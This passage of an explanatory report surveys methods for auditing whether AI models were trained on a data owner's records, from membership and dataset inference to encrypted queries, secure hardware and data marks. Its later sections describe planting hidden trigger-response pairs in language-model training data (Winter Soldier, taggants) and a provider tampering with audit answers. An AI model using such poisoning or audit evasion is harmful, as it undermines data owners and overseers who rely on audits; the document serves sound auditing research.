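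The third approach, from Maini and colleagues, tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a published text than to its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so the first book could just as easily have been about Leo Osborne. Even if a provider removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training set, the model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites. The test would wrongly indicate that the provider trained on the book.

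This objection is weaker for the bank than for a novelist, because people don't write publicly about confidential payment histories the way fans write about novels. Zhang and colleagues also give a rule that would help and doesn't require retraining a model. If the owner picks an item at random from N equally likely candidates, and the choice has no influence on the model, then the chance that the chosen item ranks among the model's k most familiar candidates is at most k/N. They apply the rule mainly to marks planted in data before release, but the same reasoning covers customers chosen by lottery.

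The choice could still influence the model indirectly. The fintech company might have sold credit scores from its licensed model, and the second company might have trained on those scores. The bank's customers would then have affected the second model even though their records were never in its training set. The bank might object to that too, but it is a different accusation from training on the records themselves.

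### Training the comparison models locally

Several newer methods are designed to work without a held-out set or without the model's probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires only the text of the model's answers. The auditor takes five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that were not trained on the dataset and fine-tunes a copy of each on it, which means training the finished model further on this smaller collection. The auditor then has five models trained on the dataset and five that were not.

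Next, the auditor selects the records for which fine-tuning moved the answers of all five models much closer to the answer in the dataset. The auditor then asks the suspect model the same questions. A record counts against the provider if the suspect's answer is clearly closer to those of all the fine-tuned models than to those of the originals. If most of the selected records count against the provider, the auditor concludes that the provider used the dataset.

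Zhou and colleagues tested this on four public collections of instructions and answers. For each collection, the method correctly classified 20 models trained on it and 20 trained on other data. In a harder test, they split each collection in half, audited one half, and fine-tuned models only on the other. The method wrongly classified 5 of these 80 models as trained on the audited half. Using more reference models, of more types, reduced the errors to 2 but often left fewer than 50 useful records for the verdict.

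The harder test is closer to the bank's situation, because the second company may have trained on another lender's very similar customers. An error rate of about 6 percent could justify asking the provider questions, but it would be a weak basis for a lawsuit.

*DATABench* (2025) had listed the reliability of auditing methods against uncooperative providers as an open question. Zhou and colleagues tested the method against several forms of evasion. Rephrasing the suspect model's answers or making them more random did not help the provider, but training on only part of the data did. On two of the collections, the method missed 3 of 10 models trained on half the data. The method needs little computation. Preparing the reference models took 4 to 18 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, and testing a suspect model then took less than half an hour.

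This only partly answers Zhang and colleagues. The five original models show only how other models behave without the data. The suspect model's provider used a different architecture and different training data, and nobody outside the company can retrain that model without the disputed records. The tests also used models fine-tuned on collections of thousands of records, so they provide little evidence about cases where a few hundred records are mixed into a much larger training set.

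### Estimating how much was used

A court or licensor may care whether a provider used 2 percent of a dataset or all of it. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates that share for image generators. The method creates unused images rather than searching for them. A second generator, of a different type from the suspect model, produces a variation of each suspect image. These variations are new, so the provider cannot have trained on them.

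Generated images contain faint technical traces that real ones lack, and a test could pick up on those traces instead of on training. The researchers therefore pass the suspect images through the same encoder and decoder that the second generator uses, which leaves similar traces on both sets. They then compute membership scores and treat the scores of the suspect set as a mixture:

scores of the suspect set = π × scores of used images + (1 − π) × scores of unused images

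The synthetic images show what unused scores look like, and a standard statistical method estimates π, the share that the provider used.

The researchers tested this on five generators trained on ImageNet, a public image collection, with 1,000 suspect images each. The estimate was most accurate on one generator, where it was off by an average of 6 percentage points. The paper describes the average error as well below 10 points for most of the models, but in its table, the estimator that did best overall had errors of about 10 or 11 points on three of the other models and 22 on the fifth, a diffusion model. The main advantage is the shorter computing time. One test takes about 43 minutes on a single processor, while an earlier method needs more than 1,500 hours to train one reference model of the same size.

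Łapacz and colleagues left out the case where the provider used none of the images because they considered it covered by ordinary dataset inference. That case matters most to an innocent provider. The typical error is 10 percentage points, so an estimate of 8 percent cannot rule out zero. The method also needs a strong generator of realistic but different data. Such generators exist for photographs but might be hard to find for credit histories.

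*DataGuard*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses real comparison data again. It measures how the suspect dataset differs from auxiliary datasets that the provider did not train on. It uses information theory to derive inequalities that should separate training data from other data, and combines the differences in a statistical test. Its developers report that it detects both full and partial use without false positives. But it still depends on auxiliary datasets that really are unused and comparable, so Zhang and colleagues' objection also applies to it. The owner also has to run the records through the model, which on a cloud service means sending them to the provider.

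### A test for tables like the bank's

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the bank's problem. A tabular foundation model is a general-purpose predictor for spreadsheet-like data. The user gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes, followed by new cases, and it predicts the new outcomes without further training. Several companies sell such models through the cloud.

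The auditor sends the suspect table in many altered forms and records how the predictions change. One version omits the past cases. Another includes the cases the model has to predict, but with false outcomes. A model that had not trained on the table would tend to copy the false outcomes, while one that had might still give the true ones. The full method takes 678 such measurements.

The researchers tested two kinds of auditor on four models. The outside auditor, like the bank, knows only some tables the provider did not use, and checks whether the suspect table looks unusual next to them. The inside auditor also knows many tables the provider used and can learn what those look like. To see how much of the result came from differences between the tables, the researchers repeated each test on a "blind" model that had trained on none of them.

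| Suspect model | Outside auditor, AUC | Same test on blind model | Inside auditor, AUC | Same test on blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| TabDPT | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

An AUC of 0.65 is far too low to accuse anyone. The inside auditor's 0.99 is much higher, but the blind model's 0.69 shows that some of it came from recognisable differences between the tables. The near-zero results for the last two models could mean that they retain little about particular tables or that the test is too weak to detect what they retain. Wahdany and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely. nanoTabPFN had trained only on synthetic tables, and when they retrained it on real ones, the AUC rose to 0.92.

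The inside test might help in a dispute by checking whether a provider's list of training tables is complete. If a court made the provider hand over the list, an expert could use it to learn what used tables look like, then check whether the bank's table, which is missing from the list, looks like one of them. But the researchers also found a signal when they trained a model on synthetic tables that copied only the broad statistics of real ones. So if the provider had trained on another lender's table with very similar statistics, the test might wrongly suggest that it had used the bank's.

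### What about large commercial models?

Researchers mostly test these methods on open models because they need to know what a model trained on to check the results, and outsiders do not know this for the largest commercial models. Researchers can also fine-tune a commercial model on known data through the provider's service. Zhou and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and a public collection called databricks-dolly-15k. Out of 9,157 questions in four categories, the fine-tuned model gave a near-copy of the collection's answer to 1,490. But the original model, which came before the collection, did so for 620. Without that baseline, an auditor could easily have taken 620 near-copies as proof that a model had trained on the collection.

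*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents CatShift, which tests whether a model was trained on a dataset by fine-tuning the model on part of it. When a model trains on new data, it partly overwrites what it learned before. Fine-tuning it on data from its original training set restores some of what was lost, so its answers change more than they would after fine-tuning on unfamiliar data. CatShift worked on both open models and models available only through an API, and it needs only their text output. It also needs a comparison set of data the model wasn't trained on. It is about the worst option for a confidential dataset, because the owner has to upload part of the data to the provider for fine-tuning.

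### Getting the model to reproduce the data

If a model writes out a long, distinctive passage from the owner's data, the owner hardly needs a baseline. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence and give a rough bound:

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of equally plausible continuations

If the owner tries 100 prompts and each has at least a billion equally plausible continuations, the chance of a false match is at most about one in ten million. The passage has to be long and unpredictable. A match is not evidence of training if the text is easy to predict, such as "5 6 7 8" after "1 2 3 4", or if it already appears in the prompt. A good summary of a book is weak evidence that the model was trained on it, because the model could have learned the plot from reviews.

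*RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025) recovered long near-verbatim passages of famous copyrighted books from commercial models such as Claude 3.7, while control books published after the models' training showed no clear sign of memorisation. Those models date from early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. A match also shows only that the model trained on the text, which may have come from another website. This is less of a problem for confidential records, since few other copies should exist.

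Most training data never comes out this way, so a failed attempt does not show that the provider left the data out of training. Famous books are more likely to come out because many copies of them appear across the internet, whereas a hospital's discharge note probably appears once. The bank cannot use this method because its suspect model returns only a probability of default.

### What each test sends to the provider

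| Test | What the provider receives | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test on single records | The facts about each customer. The bank can keep the outcome to itself. | Probabilities |
| Dataset inference (Maini and colleagues) | The full suspect and held-out texts, including altered copies | Loss or word probabilities |
| Local reference models (Zhou and colleagues) | The question part of the records. The expected answers stay with the auditor. | Text |
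| Usage estimation (Łapacz and colleagues) | Re-encoded suspect images, which look almost the same, and synthetic variations | Internal scores that image services rarely offer |
| Tests of tabular foundation models (Wahdany and colleagues) | The whole table with its outcomes, many times over, and the comparison tables | Probabilities |
| CatShift | Part of the dataset, as fine-tuning data | Text |
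| Verbatim extraction | A short prompt, such as the opening words of a passage | Text |

Verbatim extraction discloses the least, but it often finds nothing. The other tests send the provider most or all of what the owner wants to protect, unless the auditor can run the model on its own machines or hide the queries. The bank could disclose less by testing 1,000 records instead of 30,000, which would also be easier to justify under the GDPR. But if it uses dataset inference, it also has to send about as many held-out records, which belong to customers whose data it had never shared with anyone.

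## Can the owner question the model without showing it the data?

When the bank sends a customer's record to the suspect model, the provider can store a copy and learns which customers the bank is asking about. If 30,000 records arrive from one account in a week, the provider can guess that an audit is under way and change its answers. In the earlier example, the model gave a probability of 86.3 percent to what the customer had done, a logit of 1.84. If the provider lowered that probability to 77 percent, the logit would fall to 1.2, the average for models trained without the customer, and the bank would probably conclude that the provider had not used the record.

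In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the extra visibility that a check creates "audit-induced privacy exposure". They study companies that send an AI agent's planned actions to an outside safety checker, which may be curious but has no stake in the result. The bank, by contrast, would be sending its records to the company it suspects.

The owner can hide the records, or at least the choice of records, in several ways. All of them need the provider's cooperation unless it already sells a suitable service, because it has to run special software, use special machines or give an outsider access.

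### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Private information retrieval lets someone fetch an entry from a database without the operator learning which entry it was. Godinot and colleagues use it in an audit protocol called R²esPIR, which they designed to detect discrimination. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate inputs.
2. The provider runs its model on every candidate and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a short digest that commits it to that table.
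3. The auditor picks a random subset of the candidates and keeps the choice secret. To fetch one answer, it encrypts a list that has a 1 at the position it wants and 0 everywhere else.
4. The provider multiplies the table by the encrypted list and returns the result, which only the auditor can decrypt.
5. The auditor checks that the result came from the committed table. It also compares some answers with ones it already knows from another source, such as the provider's public service.

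If the table holds 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and the hidden list is 0, 1, 0, the provider computes 0.2 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.9. Since it sees only encrypted zeros and ones, it cannot tell which answer it has returned.

Retrieval was fast in Godinot and colleagues' measurements. Fetching one answer took about 1 millisecond from a table of 128 kibibytes, 28 milliseconds from one of 128 mebibytes and 3.6 seconds from one of 8 gibibytes. A table of 100,000 probabilities at four bytes each is about 400 kilobytes, so an auditor could fetch 1,000 answers in under half a minute. Running the model on 100,000 inputs instead of 1,000 is a larger burden. The extra computation hardly matters for a credit model, but it multiplies the bill for a large language model by 100.

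The protocol is meant to make cheating harder. Let d be the true gap between two groups, ε the permitted gap, n the size of the smaller group among the audited inputs, and N its size among all the candidates. Godinot and colleagues compare how many answers a provider has to change to pass:

if it knows the audited inputs: (d − ε) × n

if it does not: (d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

The square root is a safety margin. The provider does not know which inputs the auditor will draw, so it has to overcorrect to pass with probability 1 − δ. A provider willing to accept a higher risk of failing could change fewer answers.

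The researchers tried this on the Taiwanese credit-card data that Sharma also used, with 13,500 candidates and 6,750 audited inputs. To hide half the gap between men and women, a provider had to change 38 answers if it knew which inputs were being audited and 152 if it didn't. With 50 check queries, hiding the audited inputs from the provider raised the auditor's chance of catching it from 20 to only 36 percent.

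### 1,000 real records among 100,000 candidates

Suppose the bank used this protocol for a membership test and mixed 1,000 real records with 99,000 invented ones. For a provider with no other information, each record would have a 1 percent chance of being real. If the provider changed 1,000 answers at random, about 10 would be for real records, too few to affect a pooled test much. To change the answers for half of the real records, it would have to change about 50,000 answers in total, and ten check queries would have a 99.9 percent chance of catching that.

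Unconvincing decoys make it easier for the provider to identify the real record. The odds that a candidate is real start at 1 to 99. If it has a feature that is 20 times as common in real records as in invented ones, the odds rise to 20 to 99, a probability of 17 percent. If it also matches an entry in a file from another lender, the provider can be almost certain that it is real.

A guilty provider does not need to guess, because it can compare all 100,000 candidates with its own training set, find the 1,000 that match, and change only those answers before it commits to the table. In a membership audit, the protocol is therefore weakest when the accusation is true, whereas a provider facing a discrimination audit has no file that shows which inputs the auditor will draw. The bank could quietly buy honest answers to a few real records beforehand and use them as check queries, but it would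 have to disclose those records, and the provider might find them in its logs.

The protocol also reveals what the records contain and hides only which ones matter. All 1,000 real records end up on the provider's servers, and decoys would not make that disclosure lawful under terms like NIH's. Using real customers' records as decoys would expose another 99,000 people. The contents would stay secret only if the candidates included every possible record, which would mean 10²³ candidates even if each of the 23 facts could take only ten values.

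Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can still manipulate its answers across the whole candidate set. They suggest that a stronger protocol would let the auditor run a committed model on inputs the provider cannot read, but consider this too resource-intensive for most audits. The resources needed for small models have since fallen considerably.

### Running the model on encrypted records

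Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. The auditor encrypts a record and sends it to the provider, which runs its model on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer. Only the auditor has the key, so only the auditor can read the record or the answer. The provider keeps its weights on its own machines.

A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, but some steps use other functions, such as exponentials and square roots. The provider has to replace these with polynomials, which need only multiplication and addition. Near zero, for example, 1 + x + x²/2 is close to the exponential of x. The wider the range of inputs, the longer the polynomial has to be. The provider can also do only a limited number of multiplications in a row before it has to run a slow operation called bootstrapping, which makes further multiplications possible.

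*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a whole language model this way. The provider still learns the length of each text, how long the computation takes, how many queries were sent and who sent them. The auditor can hide the length by padding all its texts to the same size. In this system, the auditor has to convert each word into the numbers that represent it inside the model, so a commercial provider would have to release the weights used for that step.

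Progress has been fast. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 system called THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, on one Nvidia A100 chip, and that the paper's own system takes 24.6 seconds. It also reports a speedup for Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

These times are for a single pass over a text the auditor already has, which is enough to compute the loss. Generating new text takes at least one more pass for every token, the word or word fragment that a model processes as a unit. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, generated text entirely under encryption with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The startup Belfort is much faster. Its public preview generates two tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B, as De Poorter (2026) announced on 30 November in *Bel-0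 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*.

Another approach splits each record between two servers. To hide a customer's age of 41, the auditor sends 1,041 to one server and −1,000 to the other. If the model multiplies age by 3, the servers compute 3,123 and −3,000, and the auditor adds the results to get 123. Neither server sees the age. For any step other than addition or multiplication by a known number, the servers must exchange messages and use up random key material prepared in advance. In an audit, the provider could run one server and a regulator the other.

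*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) presents a fast system of this kind. It assumes that both servers follow the protocol and do not combine the data they hold. In its standard setting the weights are public, so a commercial provider would want to split the weights between the servers as well. An auditor and a provider can also run such a protocol directly with each other. Ma and colleagues tested two older systems designed for this. On machines without graphics processors, each took about five minutes to run BERT on 128 tokens.

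| Source | Model and task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one pass over 128 tokens | One Nvidia H100 | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one pass over 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one pass over 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B, one pass over 64 tokens | Two servers with one graphics processor each | 10.6 seconds, plus 160 gigabytes of key material |
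| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, generating one token | One H100 | 544 seconds, after 4,630 seconds for the prompt |

At these speeds, an encrypted audit of a small language model is feasible. Suppose the university wants to test 1,000 discharge notes against 1,000 held-out ones, using about 100 words of each. At 94.5 seconds per note, that takes 52.5 hours on one H100, or less than seven hours if eight chips work on separate notes. Tests that also score altered copies of each text would take several times as long. With two servers, the computation is faster, but the key material grows with the length of the text, and the servers cannot reuse it. At 64 tokens each, 2,000 notes would use up about 320 terabytes, and 100-word notes would need more. The leading commercial models are much larger than 8 billion parameters, so auditing them would require far more computing time and key material.

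The bank's case could take much less computation. Luo and colleagues' system compares an encrypted list of 256 numbers with 16 reference lists in 0.176 seconds. A simple credit model that multiplies 23 facts by weights and adds the results needs less arithmetic than that. Even at 0.176 seconds each, 30,000 records would take less than 90 minutes. Many credit models use decision trees instead, which are harder to run under encryption because they depend on comparisons. Encryption also protects the held-out customers' data, so the bank could reuse it to test the provider's next model.

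### Is it the same model?

Encrypting the queries prevents the provider from picking out individual answers to change, but the provider can answer all the queries with a different model, such as one trained without the disputed records. Fan and colleagues' system does not protect against this because it assumes the provider follows the protocol.

The auditor can check whether the provider has switched models by mixing the real records with harmless test inputs whose answers the auditor has already obtained from the ordinary service. The provider cannot tell the test inputs from the real records, so if it uses another model, some of the test answers should differ from the earlier ones by more than the small errors of encrypted arithmetic. This works best when the ordinary service returns probabilities and always gives the same answer to the same input.

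A cryptographic proof would be stronger. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Combining such proofs with encrypted queries would require more computation. The auditor would also have to confirm that the committed model was the one sold to customers.

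### Secure hardware

Secure hardware runs the model at close to normal speed. The auditor encrypts its records for a protected machine, which decrypts them internally, runs the model and encrypts the answers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a setup in which Intel processors and Nvidia B200 chips keep the inputs, answers and weights encrypted in memory and on the links between chips. For a model with 229 billion parameters on four chips, the protection reduced throughput by about 1.5 percent. When the software was poorly configured, throughput fell by 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

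Before sending anything, the auditor checks the machine's attestation, whose signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how the provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program, and how the auditor compares that fingerprint with the attestation. If public logs keep old attestations, an auditor can check months later what ran on a given day.

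An attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the approved code writes every input to a log, the attestation will still be valid, so somebody has to read the code. The attestation also has to cover the weights, or the provider could load a different model into the approved program. Even when everything works, the provider can see when queries arrive, roughly how long they are and which account sent them.

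Several companies now sell such services. Miller names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian company Cohere also offers one and plans to publish its serving software so that independent auditors can check it for leaks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI began a pilot with a small group of business customers in November 2026. If the suspect model is available through such a service, the owner could test it as an ordinary customer. The bank suspects a small credit-scoring company, which may not offer one.

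The main known weakness is physical access. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and processor and records the encrypted traffic. Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so the researchers could match repeated patterns to work out the secret key used to authenticate the machine's attestations. They could then forge attestations for machines with no protection, and pass Nvidia's check by presenting a genuine attestation from another computer.

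Intel and AMD say that their technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks, and Intel has indicated that it cannot fix current processors with an update. A customer who trusts the data centre and fears only hackers may accept this, but in an audit the provider under suspicion may own the machine. The auditor should therefore insist on a machine in a data centre run by a company with no interest in the case. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify where a machine is, or accept only processors known to be in secure places.

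The auditor should also ask which chips the service uses. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between chips. The next generation encrypts both. A language model also reads memory in a predictable order as it generates text, which might reveal information to another program on the same machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that nobody has studied this risk systematically for language models in secure hardware.

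A service can also leak for other reasons. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched whether anyone used them. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three providers. According to Miller, one was apparently Phala, which runs all its models on secure hardware. The disconnection alone does not show that anyone broke the hardware's protection.

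### A trusted arbiter

The bank could instead give its records, and the provider its model's weights, to an arbiter such as a court's expert. The arbiter runs the model on the records, using a machine disconnected from any network, and reports only the verdict. Neither party receives the other's secrets. To check that the provider has handed over the right model, the arbiter can compare the model's answers on harmless inputs with those of the public service.

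Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer this kind of on-site work for safety evaluations of general-purpose AI models. They think it is hard to arrange across borders because governments fear espionage and no international body has the authority to inspect. These obstacles matter less in a commercial dispute, where a national court can appoint an expert. Tlaie and Farrell recommend confidentiality clauses with clear penalties and deadlines, rules against conflicts of interest, and training in how to handle sensitive material.

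Using an arbiter avoids the technical overhead, but the arbiter holds both sides' secrets. Secure hardware can reduce how much the two sides must trust the arbiter. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. Asad and Grunseid have since run models with hundreds of billions of parameters on it, so the arbiter could now use a protected machine and never see the records or the weights.

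### A promise to keep nothing

The simplest arrangement is a contract in which the provider promises not to store the queries or train on them. De Poorter, whose company sells an alternative, argues that such a promise cannot prevent a breach, a takeover or a change of terms. Customers also find it hard to check whether the provider is keeping the promise. In September 2026, Kerner reported public disputes over what customer data OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had accessed and retained.

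More fundamentally, such a contract doesn't stop the provider from tampering with an audit. The provider's software has to read a record before the model can answer, so it can recognise the record and change the answer without storing anything. The contract may still be worth having, because it supports a claim for damages after a leak and helps preserve a trade secret.

### Getting enough information back

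Hiding the records does not help if the model's answers contain too little information for the test. The strongest tests need the probability of every word in the owner's text, but most hosted language models return only text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely next words.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) offers a test that needs only text. The auditor gives the model the opening of a document, has it write several continuations, and counts how many of their word sequences also appear in the real continuation. The test is poorly suited to encryption because the model has to generate text. At Kanpak and Unat's speed, a 100-token continuation would take about 15 hours with GPT-2 small, not counting the prompt. At Belfort's speed, it would take 50 seconds with a much larger model.

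Secure hardware and arbiters work better because the test can run next to the model. The test reads the probability of every word, compares the suspect texts with the held-out ones, and releases only the p-value. The owner can therefore test the model without showing its texts to the provider or receiving the probabilities. The two sides should agree on the test and the number of runs in advance. Otherwise, the owner could keep changing the test until one run happened to give a low p-value, or use thousands of runs to learn about other data in the training set.

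## Does marking the data before sharing it help?

Encrypted queries and trusted arbiters can keep the records from the provider, but the owner still doesn't know how the model would have behaved without those records. That missing comparison is why tests on unmarked data have such uncertain false-positive rates. An owner who has not yet released the data can avoid this problem by adding a data mark, a small deliberate change that can leave a recognisable trace in a model trained on the data.

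An owner who chooses the mark at random can calculate how an innocent provider's model will behave. Suppose the bank tosses a coin for each customer and, depending on the result, adds a few cents to one old bill or subtracts a few. A model trained on other data will match the coin tosses about half the time, and more often only by luck, whatever its architecture or training set. The bank can therefore work out the false-positive rate without retraining the model, which Zhang, Das and colleagues would require for unmarked data.

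### Publishing one of two versions

Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, turned this idea into a test with four steps:

1. The owner makes two versions of each item. Both stay close to the original but differ from each other as much as possible. For an image, the owner adds a faint pattern to make one version and subtracts it to make the other. For text, a paraphrasing program writes two sentences with the same meaning.
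2. The owner publishes one version, chosen by a fair coin toss, and keeps the other secret.
3. When a suspect model appears, the owner runs a membership test on both versions and notes which one looks more like training data.
4. The owner counts the pairs in which the published version won.

The audit can use any membership test. A weak test makes it more likely to miss a provider that trained on the data, but does not make a false positive more likely.

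Suppose the bank marks 1,000 records in this way, and the published version wins in 560 of the pairs. For an innocent provider:

expected count = 1,000 × 0.5 = 500

standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8

distance from chance = (560 − 500) / 15.8 ≈ 3.8 standard deviations

If the model was not trained on the data, the coin flip fixes the chance of a win at 50 percent, and the probability of a count at least this high is about 0.00007. The provider therefore cannot dispute the false-positive rate, although it could if the records were unmarked.

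To save queries, Huang and colleagues test the pairs in random order and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each pair, they update a confidence interval for the final count, and they accuse the provider once the lower end reaches a threshold T. Checking the result so often gives chance more opportunities to mislead, so the threshold has to be stricter. They prove that the false-detection rate stays below p if

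(e^(2T/N − 1) / (2T/N)^(2T/N))^(N/2) ≤ p − α

where N is the number of pairs and α limits the probability that any of the intervals misses the true count. With their usual settings of p = 0.05 and α = 0.025, the threshold for 1,000 pairs is 562, so the bank's 560 would narrowly fail. A single test after all 1,000 pairs needs only 527 at the same 5 percent level. The bank should decide which version to use before it sees any answers.

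In the researchers' main experiments on three image collections, the marked images made up a tenth of the training set. The test detected their use in all 20 trials on each collection, and the marks lowered the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. The test never reported their use in a model that had not trained on them. At typical prices for image services, an audit would cost between a few dollars and about a hundred. Detection was less reliable when the owner supplied only 1 percent of the training images. Among models that returned only labels, the test then detected the marked images in 8 of 20 trained on CIFAR-10, but in all 20 trained on CIFAR-100, whose classifiers memorise more.

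The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model, on 10,000 sentences, 1,000 of them marked. The test needed roughly 300 to 400 pairs to detect the marks after one pass through the data, and about 12 after three passes. The researchers expect the test to work similarly well on data from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses most of a language model's text, but they lacked the computing power to check. Maini and colleagues' results on single texts give reason to doubt that it would.

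### What the provider receives

The owner has to send the provider both versions of each record it tests. For image classifiers, Huang and colleagues send 16 randomly altered copies of each version, or 32 queries per pair. For a language model, they need the loss on both complete texts. A provider that never had the record would therefore receive two near-copies of it. If the provider later trained a model on its query logs, the training data would include both versions, and the bank could no longer use that pair. The random coin solves the statistical problem but doesn't keep the records confidential, so the bank would still need encrypted queries, secure hardware or an arbiter.

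A court would also have to trust that the owner used fair coin tosses to choose which versions to publish. An owner could write one natural and one clumsy version of every sentence, always publish the natural one, and get a high count from any model. Huang and colleagues suggest that an owner who wants to persuade a third party give that party commitments to both sets of versions before publication. They also suggest deriving the order of the test from those commitments, so that the owner cannot pick a favourable order. The coin tosses need similar protection. For example, the owner could commit to the pairs first and then take the tosses from a public lottery draw.

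### Testing with inputs that contain no records

Some marks let the owner test a model without sending any of the data. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) did this for image classifiers in *Data Taggants*. The owner creates ten secret keys, each an image of random coloured pixels paired with a random label from the 1,000 possible ones. No real photograph looks like a key, so an ordinary model's answer is unrelated to the secret label.

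The owner trains a model and calculates how its weights would change if it learned the keys. The owner then makes faint changes to a few ordinary images so that training on them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction. These images keep their correct labels, and the keys never go into the dataset. Later, the owner sends the suspect model only the random pixels from each key and checks whether the key's secret label is among the model's ten most likely answers. A model that wasn't trained on the marked data has a 1 percent chance of matching each key, so its chance of matching nine or more out of ten is about 10⁻¹⁷.

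With 0.1 percent of the images altered, the trained models matched 87.5 percent of the keys on average, with no measurable loss of accuracy. But in this experiment the provider's model had the same design as the owner's, and both sides prepared their images the same way. When the preparation differed, the match rate fell to 15 or 32.5 percent. When the two sides also used different families of model, it was about 10 percent, or one key out of ten. A model that never trained on the marked data would match at least one key almost 10 percent of the time, so that result is very weak evidence. The researchers also left open what happens when the provider trains on only part of the dataset or mixes it with other data, as the second credit company probably would.

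The method would be harder to use on a credit model with only two answers, because a model that wasn't trained on the marked data would still match each key half the time. It would have about a one in a thousand chance of matching ten keys out of ten. The bank would need dozens of keys, and would have to hold some back, since the provider could log the ones it received and block them.

*Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) adapts taggants to sound recordings, and *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to language models. In the text version, each key is a meaningless prompt with a random secret response. The owner scatters specially constructed passages through the data, and a model that trains on them learns the response even though it never appears in the training data. Altering less than 0.005 percent of the tokens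 was enough for a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵ on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The owner has to know the suspect model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens, and needs the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which some commercial services provide. An optimisation program chooses the tokens in the inserted passages, so the passages probably don't read like normal sentences, and a provider that filters its text for quality might remove them.

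### Rewriting text with a secret key

*Leave No TRACE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to mark text through the choice of words. The owner has a language model rewrite the dataset using SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method for labelling AI-generated text. Each time the model chooses a word, a secret key and the preceding words determine a hidden score for every possible next word, and the model chooses high-scoring words slightly more often. Without the key, the text looks ordinary, because the favoured words change with the context.

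A model fine-tuned on such text picks up some of the same preferences. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) introduced the term "radioactivity" for this effect. TRACE tests for it by putting the dataset's own questions to the suspect model and collecting 100,000 tokens of answers. It keeps the 40,000 tokens where another model's predictions were most uncertain, since the mark has little influence where only one word fits. It then uses the key to compute their average score.

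In a simplified version, each token scores 0 or 1. For an unmarked model, the average over 40,000 tokens should be 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 / √40,000 = 0.0025. An average of 0.51 would be four standard deviations above that, and the probability of an average at least that high by chance is about 0.00003.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested three small open models on four collections of questions and answers. Ten of the 12 combinations gave p-values below 10⁻⁷, but the other two gave 0.03 and 0.05, which would be weak grounds for an accusation. The test requires only the model's text output, but the owner has to send the questions as prompts, or excerpts if the documents aren't in question-and-answer form. A hospital would therefore still disclose parts of its discharge notes.

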